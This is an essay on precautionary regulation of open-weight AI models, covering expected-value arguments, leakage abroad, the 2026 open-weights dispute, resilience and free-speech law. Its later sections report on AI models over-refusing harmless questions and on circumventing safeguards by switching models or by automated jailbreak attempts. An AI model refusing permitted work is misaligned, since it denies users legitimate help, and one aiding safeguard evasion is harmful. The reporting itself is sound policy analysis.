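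Precaution can be defended even if Peterson's theorems hold. As Stewart describes the result, the formulations that Peterson considered conflict with other important principles of rational choice, so a supporter can keep one of them by giving up one of those principles. It seems better to give up the requirement that avoiding catastrophe take strict priority over everything else. A government can count a catastrophe as an extremely large but finite loss and require less proof before acting against it, without sacrificing every other benefit for a small reduction in risk. The theorems also do not apply to the mildest wording of the precautionary principle, because it does not rank options.

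### Tiny chances of vast losses

A large enough finite loss can still dominate the calculation. If someone values human extinction at $10,000 trillion, the break-even probability for a rule like the one in the example falls to one in 200,000 a year. If they value the loss a thousand times higher, the probability falls to one in 200 million. An advocate could then justify almost any restriction by describing a worse disaster, without giving any evidence that it might happen.

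Most writers respond by setting a minimum standard of plausibility. According to the philosopher Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle disagree about nearly everything else but seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. This rules out the invented alien landing, but it is harder to say exactly where realistic possibilities begin. A fixed cut-off also lets risks add up if officials apply it to one decision at a time. A government that ignored every risk below one in a million could approve 10,000 models, each just under the cut-off, that together carried a risk of nearly 1%. It would do better to apply the cut-off to its whole policy on publishing such models.

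An equally serious problem is that doubts about whether a precaution works matter more when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the approval rule reduces the risk by 20% and a 40% chance that it increases it by 30%, perhaps by leaving defenders with worse tools. Its average effect is zero, however large the catastrophe. But when the catastrophe is enormous, slightly different estimates would make the rule look either immensely valuable or immensely harmful. A government that justifies a measure by the size of the possible loss therefore needs better evidence than usual that the measure would help.

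Societies also have limited money to spend on precaution. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and as many others that are merely very bad, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends heavily to remove even one of the catastrophic hazards, it may have nothing left to address the ones that are very likely to happen.

### The value of waiting

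All these rules assume that a government must decide once and for all. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more is an extra reason to delay an irreversible step, even for a society that doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher used the example of a natural area, which a society can preserve now and develop later but cannot restore once it is developed. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein compares such a delay to buying an option, a payment that keeps a later choice open.

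Suppose there is a 25% chance that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 2% for the next ten years, and a 75% chance that it is zero. The average is 0.5%, the break-even figure. Each year of the approval rule costs $10 billion and, if the risk is 2%, prevents $40 billion of expected loss. The table compares each policy with publishing now, in billions of dollars, ignoring interest.

| Policy | If the yearly risk is 2% | If there is no risk | Average |
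|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict for all ten years | +300 | −100 | 0 |
| Restrict for one year, learn the truth, then decide | +300 | −10 | +67.5 |
| Restrict for one year, learn nothing, then publish | +30 | −10 | 0 |

Publishing now and never publishing are equally good on average. A temporary restriction is worth $67.5 billion if it shows whether the danger is real and nothing otherwise, because all of the gain comes from using that answer to decide whether to keep the restriction.

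Imperfect research can still justify a temporary restriction. If a year's research detected a real danger 80% of the time and gave a false alarm 10% of the time, the restriction would be worth about $47 billion. A test about as weak as the 2025 laboratory trial, with a 36% chance of detecting a real danger and a 5% chance of a false alarm, would be worth about $21 billion. But each further year before a definite answer reduces the value by $7.5 billion.

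The result depends on publication being irreversible. If a developer could withdraw a model after release, society could release it, study it for a year and restrict it only if it proved dangerous. That policy would also be worth $67.5 billion. Models that companies offer over the internet are close to this case, so the argument gives little support for delaying them. Restrictions can be irreversible too. If a legislature passed the approval rule and then could not repeal it, the one-year restriction would become the ten-year one, and its value would fall to zero.

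The restriction must also allow research on the risks to continue. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that open-weight models can advance research on AI risks. If outside researchers could study a model only after its publication, delaying publication by a year might produce no new knowledge, so they would need some other access to the model during that year.

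### A duty to regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. In their view, precaution has spread far enough beyond environmental law to be a general principle of international law. The principle requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and they think the warnings from many AI experts meet that condition. On this argument, states have a duty of care. An international tribunal held in 2011 that this duty applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They connect the duty to the right to life because international bodies already monitor human rights and hear complaints about them. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, so the duty would fall on the states that govern them.

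The argument for precaution is weakest on the precautionary principle's legal status, which Druzin and colleagues acknowledge is disputed. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty before it.

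The proposed duty is also stronger than most of the examples cited for it support. Under it, states should not authorise AI products until people fully understand the possible adverse effects. No developer could meet that standard for a general-purpose tool. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), one of the main cases cited, the European Court of Human Rights faulted Romania for failing to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. In another, a tribunal told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear plant. Cases like these support a duty to investigate dangers and cooperate with other countries, which a state could carry out without adopting the approval rule.

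Druzin and colleagues also reject the argument that AI's certain benefits outweigh its speculative dangers. They argue that international law calls for cost-effective measures, which means reaching a goal at the lowest cost, not showing that the benefits exceed the costs. They cite Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which is a fair use of his 2005 book, but his 2024 essay makes the case for precaution depend on what people would give up. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn".

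### Policies that hold up under different forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify a probability for unobserved AI risks, so they want governments to stop looking for the policy with the best expected value. They recommend robust policies, which still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They also want policies that people with a wide range of values can accept, which for them means avoiding restrictions on freedom that some people could reasonably reject.

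Early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government all pass the test. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, also doubts that regulators can manage AI as an ordinary risk, because rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for specific uses to general ones.

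Narayanan and Kapoor reject licences for powerful models and bans on publishing weights. They argue that determined attackers could ignore a licensing law, and that society would depend more heavily on a few models and be more exposed to their flaws. They also think that controls on dangerous materials and equipment work against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI.

The approval rule fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test of robustness because it wastes $10 billion a year if the danger isn't real. But publishing the weights fails it too, since on the ten-year figures it gives up $30 billion a year in net protection if the danger is real. They partly acknowledge this by putting the release of open models in a separate category of policies, which would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They say governments should pursue these policies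 cautiously and be ready to change course, but once a model's weights are published, a government can change course only for later models.

Their appeal to reasonable disagreement has a similar problem. A researcher who doubts the danger can reasonably object to losing access to a model, but someone who takes the danger seriously can also reasonably object to bearing a risk that others created and nobody can undo. A government that weighs only the researcher's objection assumes that limiting freedom is worse than exposing people to danger. Many liberals would defend that assumption, but other people reject it based on their own values.

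Robust policies can still change the decision about the approval rule. Suppose better defences against every kind of outbreak halved the risk, lowering the yearly chance in the dangerous case from 2% to 1%. Restricting publication for all ten years would then cost twice as much as it saved. Restricting it for one year and learning the truth would still be worth $17.5 billion.

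## Counting what a restriction costs when the tool has many uses

The approval rule's cost of $10 billion a year is invented, and a government would have to estimate the cost of a real one. That is hard for a general-purpose tool because many of the people who would lose a benefit would never know it. The government would also have to ask whether the rule could remove 20% of the risk when developers in other countries can publish similar models.

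### What there is to lose

| Loss | How an analyst could estimate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to present users | Ask users how much money they would want for going without | People answer about AI in general, not about one model |
| Products that nobody builds | Use forecasts of AI's effect on productivity | Nobody can tell which products a rule would prevent |
| Research | Ask researchers which studies need the weights themselves | Nobody knows what a finding is worth before someone makes it |
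| Competition | Compare prices before and after an open-weight rival appears | Prices also fall for other reasons |
| Defence | Count, for example, the software flaws that defenders find with the model | Attackers can use the same ability |

The losses overlap. For example, a tool that finds software flaws is both a product and a defence, so an analyst who added up the rows would count it twice.

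An American restriction in June 2026 blocked much more than it targeted. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, including Americans, whatever they were using the models for.

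### What users say AI is worth

The best estimates of what present users would lose come from surveys that ask Americans to put a price on doing without AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,500 users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a particular sum, which they chose at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $98 in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026. They then multiplied the average by the number of users and by twelve months:

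$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 = $172 billion a year

The same calculation for 2025 gives $116 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate, putting the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the rise in the total over that period came from new users.

These totals are consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. Companies took in about $14 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025, so an official who counted only lost sales would miss most of the loss.

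The average depends heavily on a minority of users. Half of the users in March 2026 would have given up AI for a month for about $11, and if everyone had valued it at that amount, the total would have been about $16 billion. But 12% turned down even $500, and they account for roughly half of the average even if each is counted at exactly $500.

The true total could be higher, because some of those people might have wanted thousands of dollars and the calculation leaves out users over 64. It could also be lower, because nobody in the survey actually had to give anything up and people who answer online surveys may be keener on AI than most. About a quarter of the users in the March survey had access to a paid subscription, which would be about 14% of adults. But *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a study of the card payments of 174 million American consumers,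 found that only 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Subscriptions bought by employers probably explain some of the difference, since the card data exclude them.

A bigger problem for the approval rule is that the survey question was about losing all AI. Someone who could not download one new model would still have the hosted models and the older open ones. Egan and colleagues found that consumers treat AI services as increasingly close substitutes, so access to one is worth less to a person who already has another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked what payment people would accept because their respondents already had the tools. That question usually produces higher figures than asking what people would pay. Under the approval rule, people would go without something they had never had, so asking what they would pay may be more suitable.

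Suppose that 5% of the $183 billion depends on open weights and that users could replace half of that with hosted models. The rule would then cost American consumers about $4.6 billion a year, before counting businesses and researchers. Both percentages are invented, and they affect the answer more than refining the survey would.

### People missing from the count

A survey covers only people who already use a tool. In December 2024, a smaller survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median user would have given up AI for a month for 52 cents. Fifteen months later, the figure was over $11. An official who had used the first survey to estimate the cost of a ten-year restriction would have got a very low number that was out of date within two years.

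Encryption is an older example. The American government restricted it in the 1990s, when hardly anybody banked or shopped online. Encryption later made both possible, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Economists can partly fill this gap with forecasts. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projected that AI would make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. In an economy of about $30 trillion, 1.5% is $450 billion a year, so a restriction that prevented one-fiftieth of that gain would cost $9 billion a year. The forecasters warn that they had little data. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on overall productivity growth has been small so far.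 The forecast could still be right, because companies often need years to reorganise around a new technology. But the largest loss on the list remains mostly a prediction, much like the catastrophe. Adding the forecast to the survey total could also count some benefits twice, since nearly half of the surveyed users use AI for work.

The victims of a future catastrophe can't answer a survey either, but the $10 trillion in the break-even calculation represents their losses. If a patient's treatment comes ten years late because a researcher could not get a model, the calculation includes that loss only if somebody estimates it too.

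### Who gains when access narrows

Some companies would benefit from a restriction. If people cannot download a model, more of them have to rent one, and the developers that sell access can charge more. Getting approval also takes a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large developer's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that banning American businesses from using open-weight models "would protect US AI companies from competition".

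The gain might be modest in the consumer market. Egan and colleagues found that only 20% to 45% of paying customers stay with a provider for a year, and that switching rises when a company releases a major new model. They expect competition among the large providers to hold prices down unless one gets well ahead in quality. Businesses probably have more to lose, since many use open models to keep their data in-house or to avoid depending on one supplier.

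Higher prices are also only partly a cost to society. If customers paid $3 billion a year more for the same service, that money would move from customers to companies and would not belong in the $10 billion. The $10 billion should include the value lost by customers who stopped using the service or never started. The transfer still affects the politics, because companies that expect to profit from a restriction can pay lobbyists to argue for it, while people who would have benefited from an unbuilt product don't know that they should object.

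### When the same weights appear abroad

A restriction does less good if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, a problem known as leakage. Suppose developers release a new generation of models every year, and a foreign developer publishes comparable weights three months after the approval rule blocks a model at home. If the rule works fully until then and not at all afterwards, it protects people for a quarter of the year. The share of the risk it removes falls from 20% to 5%, and the break-even probability rises from 0.5% to 2% a year.

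Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a running list of findings in *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nathan Lambert gave a less formal judgment in the newsletter Interconnects. The last column of the table shows the result of the calculation above for each gap, using the invented figures for the approval rule.

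| Date | Source | Ability compared | Gap in months | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 | 2% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | General | 8 | 0.75% |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | Interconnects | General | 3 to 5 | 1.2% to 2% |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 | 0.9% to 1.5% |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 | 0.9% to 1% |

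The groups used different tests, so the table doesn't show a clear trend. AISI did find that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. The size of the gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, seemed to many people nearly equal to the best American models, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest of them at hacking.

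None of these comparisons covers biology, the subject of the approval rule. They also give the longest time the rule could delay public access to a capability. A four-month gap between open and closed models is relevant if a developer wants to publish the best model in the world, but most developers of such models keep the weights private anyway. If the model awaiting approval is only as good as the open models already in circulation, as Beam roughly was, the rule doesn't delay access to that level of capability, and no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

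Safeguards on hosted models can be avoided in a similar way. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that 52 models given dangerous biology questions refused anywhere from under 10% to almost all of them. No open-weight model came close to the most cautious model. An attacker refused by one company's model can therefore try one that someone else has published.

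Leakage may lower the cost of the rule as well as its benefit. A hospital that can download a comparable foreign model loses less when the rule holds back a domestic one. If the yearly cost fell to $5 billion while the rule removed 5% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 1% instead of 2%. But the cost may fall less than the benefit, because an attacker will use any model that works, while a hospital or a government agency may have rules against using a Chinese one. The Next Web made this point about the June directive, describing it as taking an ability away only "from the people who follow the rules". Anthropic had complained at the time that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

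An international agreement would reduce leakage directly. Amodei thinks safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would be in danger too. Until one exists, a government should base its estimate on what foreign developers are likely to publish, and the table suggests they will publish something comparable within a year.

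### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

Kimi K3 made this a political argument. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model cost a fraction of what its American rivals did, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

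On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations signed an open letter against restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) credits Nvidia with organising it, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft and counts 235 signers by 2 August. The early signers included Meta, Mistral and Reflection AI, which all publish weights. OpenAI and Google joined a few days later and are listed with Amazon in the longer list attached to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

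The signers argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition between companies, and give customers control of their data. They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they thought defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They asked for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warned against "premature restrictions". Read literally, the demand for demonstrated harms would rule out acting on any unobserved risk, even one supported by good experimental evidence.

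Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He wrote that they may be riskier than closed models, because it is hard to add safeguards or monitor use and nobody can withdraw a released model, but that testing should establish whether they are. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted stricter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

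He disagreed with the letter most clearly over defence. He worried that a capable model could help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas defending against it would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He wanted tests before release to settle the question, but they would settle only half of it. Tests can show what a model enables an attacker to do, but not how fast a country would produce and distribute a vaccine.

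Masnick was unconvinced. He considered distillation a way of learning from other people's results, much as AI companies learned from copyrighted books. He argued that restricting open models would ensure that programmers built the next generation of software on foreign models. He also noted that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. But OpenAI and Google also sell access to closed models, and they signed. Commercial interests are a reason to check the companies' factual claims, especially the claim about defenders, because both sides rely on it without much evidence from biology.

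The two sides may disagree less about the approval rule than they seemed to. The signers objected to prohibiting open weights but welcomed rigorous evaluation, and Amodei objected to a ban but wanted compulsory testing. Neither text settles what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its test. If the government could then forbid publication, mandatory testing would work much like the approval rule. Amodei's argument against a ban also does not count against the approval rule, because that rule restricts what developers publish, and published weights do reach attackers.

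### Resilience in place of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spend less effort on keeping abilities away from people and more on resilience, society's capacity to withstand a harm and recover from it. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute made resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. They drew on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguished four ways of governing a new technology:

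- **Risk analysis:** officials estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, and set rules to match.
- **Precaution:** officials restrict the technology before anyone has established the harm.
- **Liability:** people who suffer harm can sue those who caused it.
- **Resilience:** society prepares to absorb the harm and recover, wherever it comes from.

Risk analysis and precaution both require people to identify dangers before a technology is released. Marchant and Stevens thought people could rarely do this well for emerging technologies. Liability doesn't require that foresight, but victims may be unable to prove what caused their injury, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work. Liability would be particularly weak against the catastrophe in the example, because no developer could pay $10 trillion.

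In the May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an intervention as "extraordinary" if it restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. They treat these three marks as matters of degree, and the more of them a measure has, the stronger they think its justification must be. The approval rule has the first two, because it anticipates harm and burdens developers instead of attackers, but it would avoid the third if a legislature passed it after ordinary debate. The June directive arguably had all three.

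Narayanan and Kapoor expect such interventions to grow. Controls on nuclear weapons have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, so a government serious about keeping an ability out of reach would have to license models, restrict open weights and limit access to hosted models, then do the same for the next powerful technology. This is a fair warning about permanent denial, but a government could adopt one limited rule without taking the further steps, and they themselves accept export controls on chips as a modest measure.

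Their best example of resilience is automated software testing. Programs called fuzzers find flaws in other programs by feeding them huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone can download one. Attackers could use them, but governments did not need to restrict them because defenders benefited more. Defenders had fuller access to their own systems, and they made fuzzers a standard part of security work.

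The comparison with AI has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that teenagers could bring down major shopping websites in the early days of the internet. Defenders also have to get a fix to users before attackers learn from it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 for each attack. Software companies can respond by shipping fixes faster, but people's immune systems can't be updated in the same way.

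For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor propose defences at the later steps of an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request, which is called gene-synthesis screening, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures remain useful after another model is published, but they can also be evaded, since an attacker may find a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening also has two of the three marks, because it anticipates harm and inconveniences suppliers and honest customers. Still, it is better than the approval rule in one respect, because it affects a narrow group of purchases and leaves the model's other uses alone.

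Resilience can also change the calculation for the approval rule. If better public health measures halved the damage from a biological catastrophe, to $5 trillion, the rule's break-even probability would double, to 1%. If leakage also meant that the rule removed only 5% of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 4%.

### Where resilience may not be enough

The May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson. By its account, Thompson agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly, as earlier technologies did. But he thinks its dangers are abnormal because it gains abilities that even its developers did not foresee, including in hacking and biology. He concludes that governments may be right to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

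Narayanan and Kapoor object that Thompson never specifies which restrictions he has in mind. That is a weakness in a proposal, but it does not answer his point about unforeseen abilities. His point gives some support to both general defences and restrictions. If nobody knows what a model will be able to do, a rule about biology may miss the ability that matters, while general defences could still help. But publishing the weights of a model that has not been fully tested is a poor idea, because nobody can take them back.

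Another difficulty is that resilience needs a capable government. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to help hospitals, schools and small utilities that have no security staff. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is not known for doing this well and has taken little concrete action even on measures that both camps support. In its spring 2026 survey of AI and biology, NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, named the introduction of a biosecurity bill in the Senate as the most significant policy development. A bill still has to be passed and carried out before it provides any defence.

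An official should compare the policies as the government would probably carry them out, because comparing a well-funded resilience programme with a badly run approval office is misleading. Restrictions appeal partly because they need less cooperation. But an approval office would still need scientists who could test a frontier model, and a weak government may struggle to hire them.

A few months' delay might be useful if defenders were ready to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor are open to testing models before release because it could give defenders time to prepare. That time is probably more useful in software, where a company can repair a flaw in days, than in biology, where Amodei estimates the response takes years.

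Recovery also has to be possible. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that countries which limit the damage from AI accidents could end up ahead of countries that develop AI first, because what counts is the benefit left after the losses. His argument is persuasive for the incidents he bases it on, which might cost millions to billions of dollars and fall well short of a national catastrophe. It does not apply to human extinction or a permanent loss of control, because nobody could recover from them. The biological catastrophe in the example falls in between, because society would rebuild but the deaths could not be undone. Stronger hospitals and faster vaccines would reduce the number of deaths, which is a reason to fund them whatever happens to the approval rule.

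Narayanan and Kapoor concede that releasing open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The same concern applies to making AI widely available to defenders. Gene-synthesis screening and better software repair do not carry that risk, so a government unsure how powerful AI will become can begin with them and decide separately on the wider release of models.

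## Testing the rule against freedom of expression and access to knowledge

A government could conclude that the approval rule is worth $10 billion a year and still lose in court, because the rights to speak and to learn protect people even from laws whose benefits exceed their costs. In the United States, the First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". In most of Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas".

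### Whose freedom is at stake

The developer has the most obvious complaint, since the rule could stop it from publishing something it made. The strength of that complaint depends on whether model weights count as speech, which lawyers dispute.

Users have a separate interest in asking questions and receiving answers. The US Supreme Court recognised a right to receive information in Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), when it struck down a federal law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A reader's right to receive information doesn't require the AI system to have rights. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies partly on the reader's right. EFF, a digital-rights group, argued in June 2026 that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as language models.

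Under the approval rule, users could still put questions to the hosted version of the same model. But the company hosting it can see their questions, refuse to answer them and close their accounts. This matters most to people who have reason to fear their own government. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in December 2026, argues that activists need open-weight models to fight authoritarian rule.

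The public also has an interest in open science. CDT (2024), another digital-rights group, told the US government that open models have many likely benefits that hosted systems lack. For example, other scientists can repeat an experiment on the same open model years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw a hosted one.

### Harmless questions that models refuse

If people can't download a model, more of them will depend on hosted models whose safeguards sometimes refuse harmless questions. FORTRESS, a benchmark Scale AI published in 2025, pairs each of 500 dangerous requests about weapons, terrorism and crime with a harmless request on a similar subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.8 out of 100 for refusing the harmless requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.4, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored almost zero. Claude also gave much less help with the dangerous requests, with a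 risk score of 14 compared with 66 for Gemini and 78 for DeepSeek.

Better filters can reduce this trade-off. In 2025, Anthropic tested filters designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters cut the success rate of automated attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while raising the share of ordinary conversations that the model refused by only 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version had caused far more refusals.

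These results are old by AI standards, and neither test was limited to scientific questions. Biologists probably get more refusals than the general public, because their routine questions resemble the ones filters are designed to detect.

When dangerous questions are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can refuse many harmless questions for each dangerous one it catches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that biologists and students ask a million questions, ten of which are dangerous, and that a filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. It would refuse about 10,000 harmless questions, or more than 1,000 for each dangerous one it caught. That might be justified if one dangerous answer could contribute to a catastrophe and most people could rephrase their question. It is harder to justify for a researcher who works on a dangerous pathogen every day and has no unfiltered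 model to use.

### How much proof American courts want

American courts apply different standards to different kinds of laws that affect speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), the most important question is often whether a law targets speech because of its subject or message. If it does, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a law limits speech only as a side effect of regulating something else, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy. Courts apply an even more lenient standard to laws that compel companies to disclose plain facts, although these laws also raise a free-speech question.

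Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) shows how courts treat uncertain evidence under strict scrutiny. California had banned the sale of violent video games to children, relying on psychologists' studies. In one of them, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The Supreme Court struck down the law because the state could not show "a direct causal link" between the games and harm to children. The Court said that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

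Under Brown, uncertainty about the harm is enough to defeat the law. This is nearly the reverse of the precautionary principle, which in its mildest wording holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction.

The Court was much more willing to accept a prediction in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). A federal law made it a crime to give material support, including training, to foreign terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The government argued that even this help could free up the group's resources for violence and make it look more legitimate. The Court upheld the law as applied to the plaintiffs, holding that the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" when trying to prevent imminent harm to national security.

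TikTok v. Garland (2025) comes closer to an unobserved risk. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, partly because the Chinese government might obtain data on 170 million American users. The Court accepted that China might not yet have used the company to obtain such data, but it upheld the law because the government's prediction was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. The Nation (2025) read the ruling as a sign that the justices did not want to constrain the government on social media and AI.

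National security explains part of the difference between these cases, since judges have less confidence in their predictions about foreign enemies than about children and video games. The kind of restriction matters too. California had banned sales because of what the games depicted. The TikTok law concerned who owned the app, and Americans could have kept posting the same videos under a new owner. The terrorism law restricted speech because of its content, but only speech coordinated with listed foreign groups, so anyone could still praise those groups independently. The standards are not perfectly consistent. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented in both Brown, where he wanted more deference to the legislature about video games, and Holder, where he wanted more proof about terrorism.

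Even intermediate scrutiny sets a minimum standard of evidence. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court said the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation will reduce them directly and materially. This resembles the European court's rule in *Pfizer* against acting on mere conjecture.

Lawyers disagree about how much regulation these precedents allow. The law firm Benesch, in *Supreme Court 2025* (2026), thinks online businesses are now legally easier to regulate, because in 2025 the Court upheld an age-verification law as well as the TikTok law. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

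The approval rule has something in common with both lines of cases. It concerns a national security threat, but it would also limit what Americans publish to other Americans, most of whom have no connection with any enemy.

### What happened with encryption

The closest precedent is encryption, because the American government restricted useful software out of fear of what criminals and enemies would do with it. Until 1996 the government classed strong encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence, and officials treated posting it on the internet as an export.

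In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the resulting criminal investigation in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in 1996, after about three years, without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. US export controls did not cover printed books, so volunteers in Europe could later scan the printed code of a newer version and rebuild the program.

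Two academics challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, by two votes to one, because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. But the judges added, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 2000 another appeals court agreed with him that source code is protected speech. But it sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the controls, and said that national security could sometimes outweigh the right to publish.

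By then the government was already relaxing its controls. American software companies had complained for years that foreign competitors were selling products with stronger encryption. In January 2000 new rules let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. The court in Bernstein's case had withdrawn its opinion to rehear the case but never issued a new one. EFF, which backed his lawsuit, says the litigation helped establish that "code is speech". That is a fair slogan for source code, but neither ruling protected everything a computer can run.

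The feared harm did occur, but later and on a smaller scale than officials had warned. The US courts began counting encrypted wiretaps in 2001, but investigators reported none whose contents they could not read until 2012, when there were four. Such failures became much more common after phone makers turned encryption on by default. Even then, the FBI overstated the problem. It said it had been unable to open almost 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had miscounted. The true figure was reportedly between 1,000 and 2,000.

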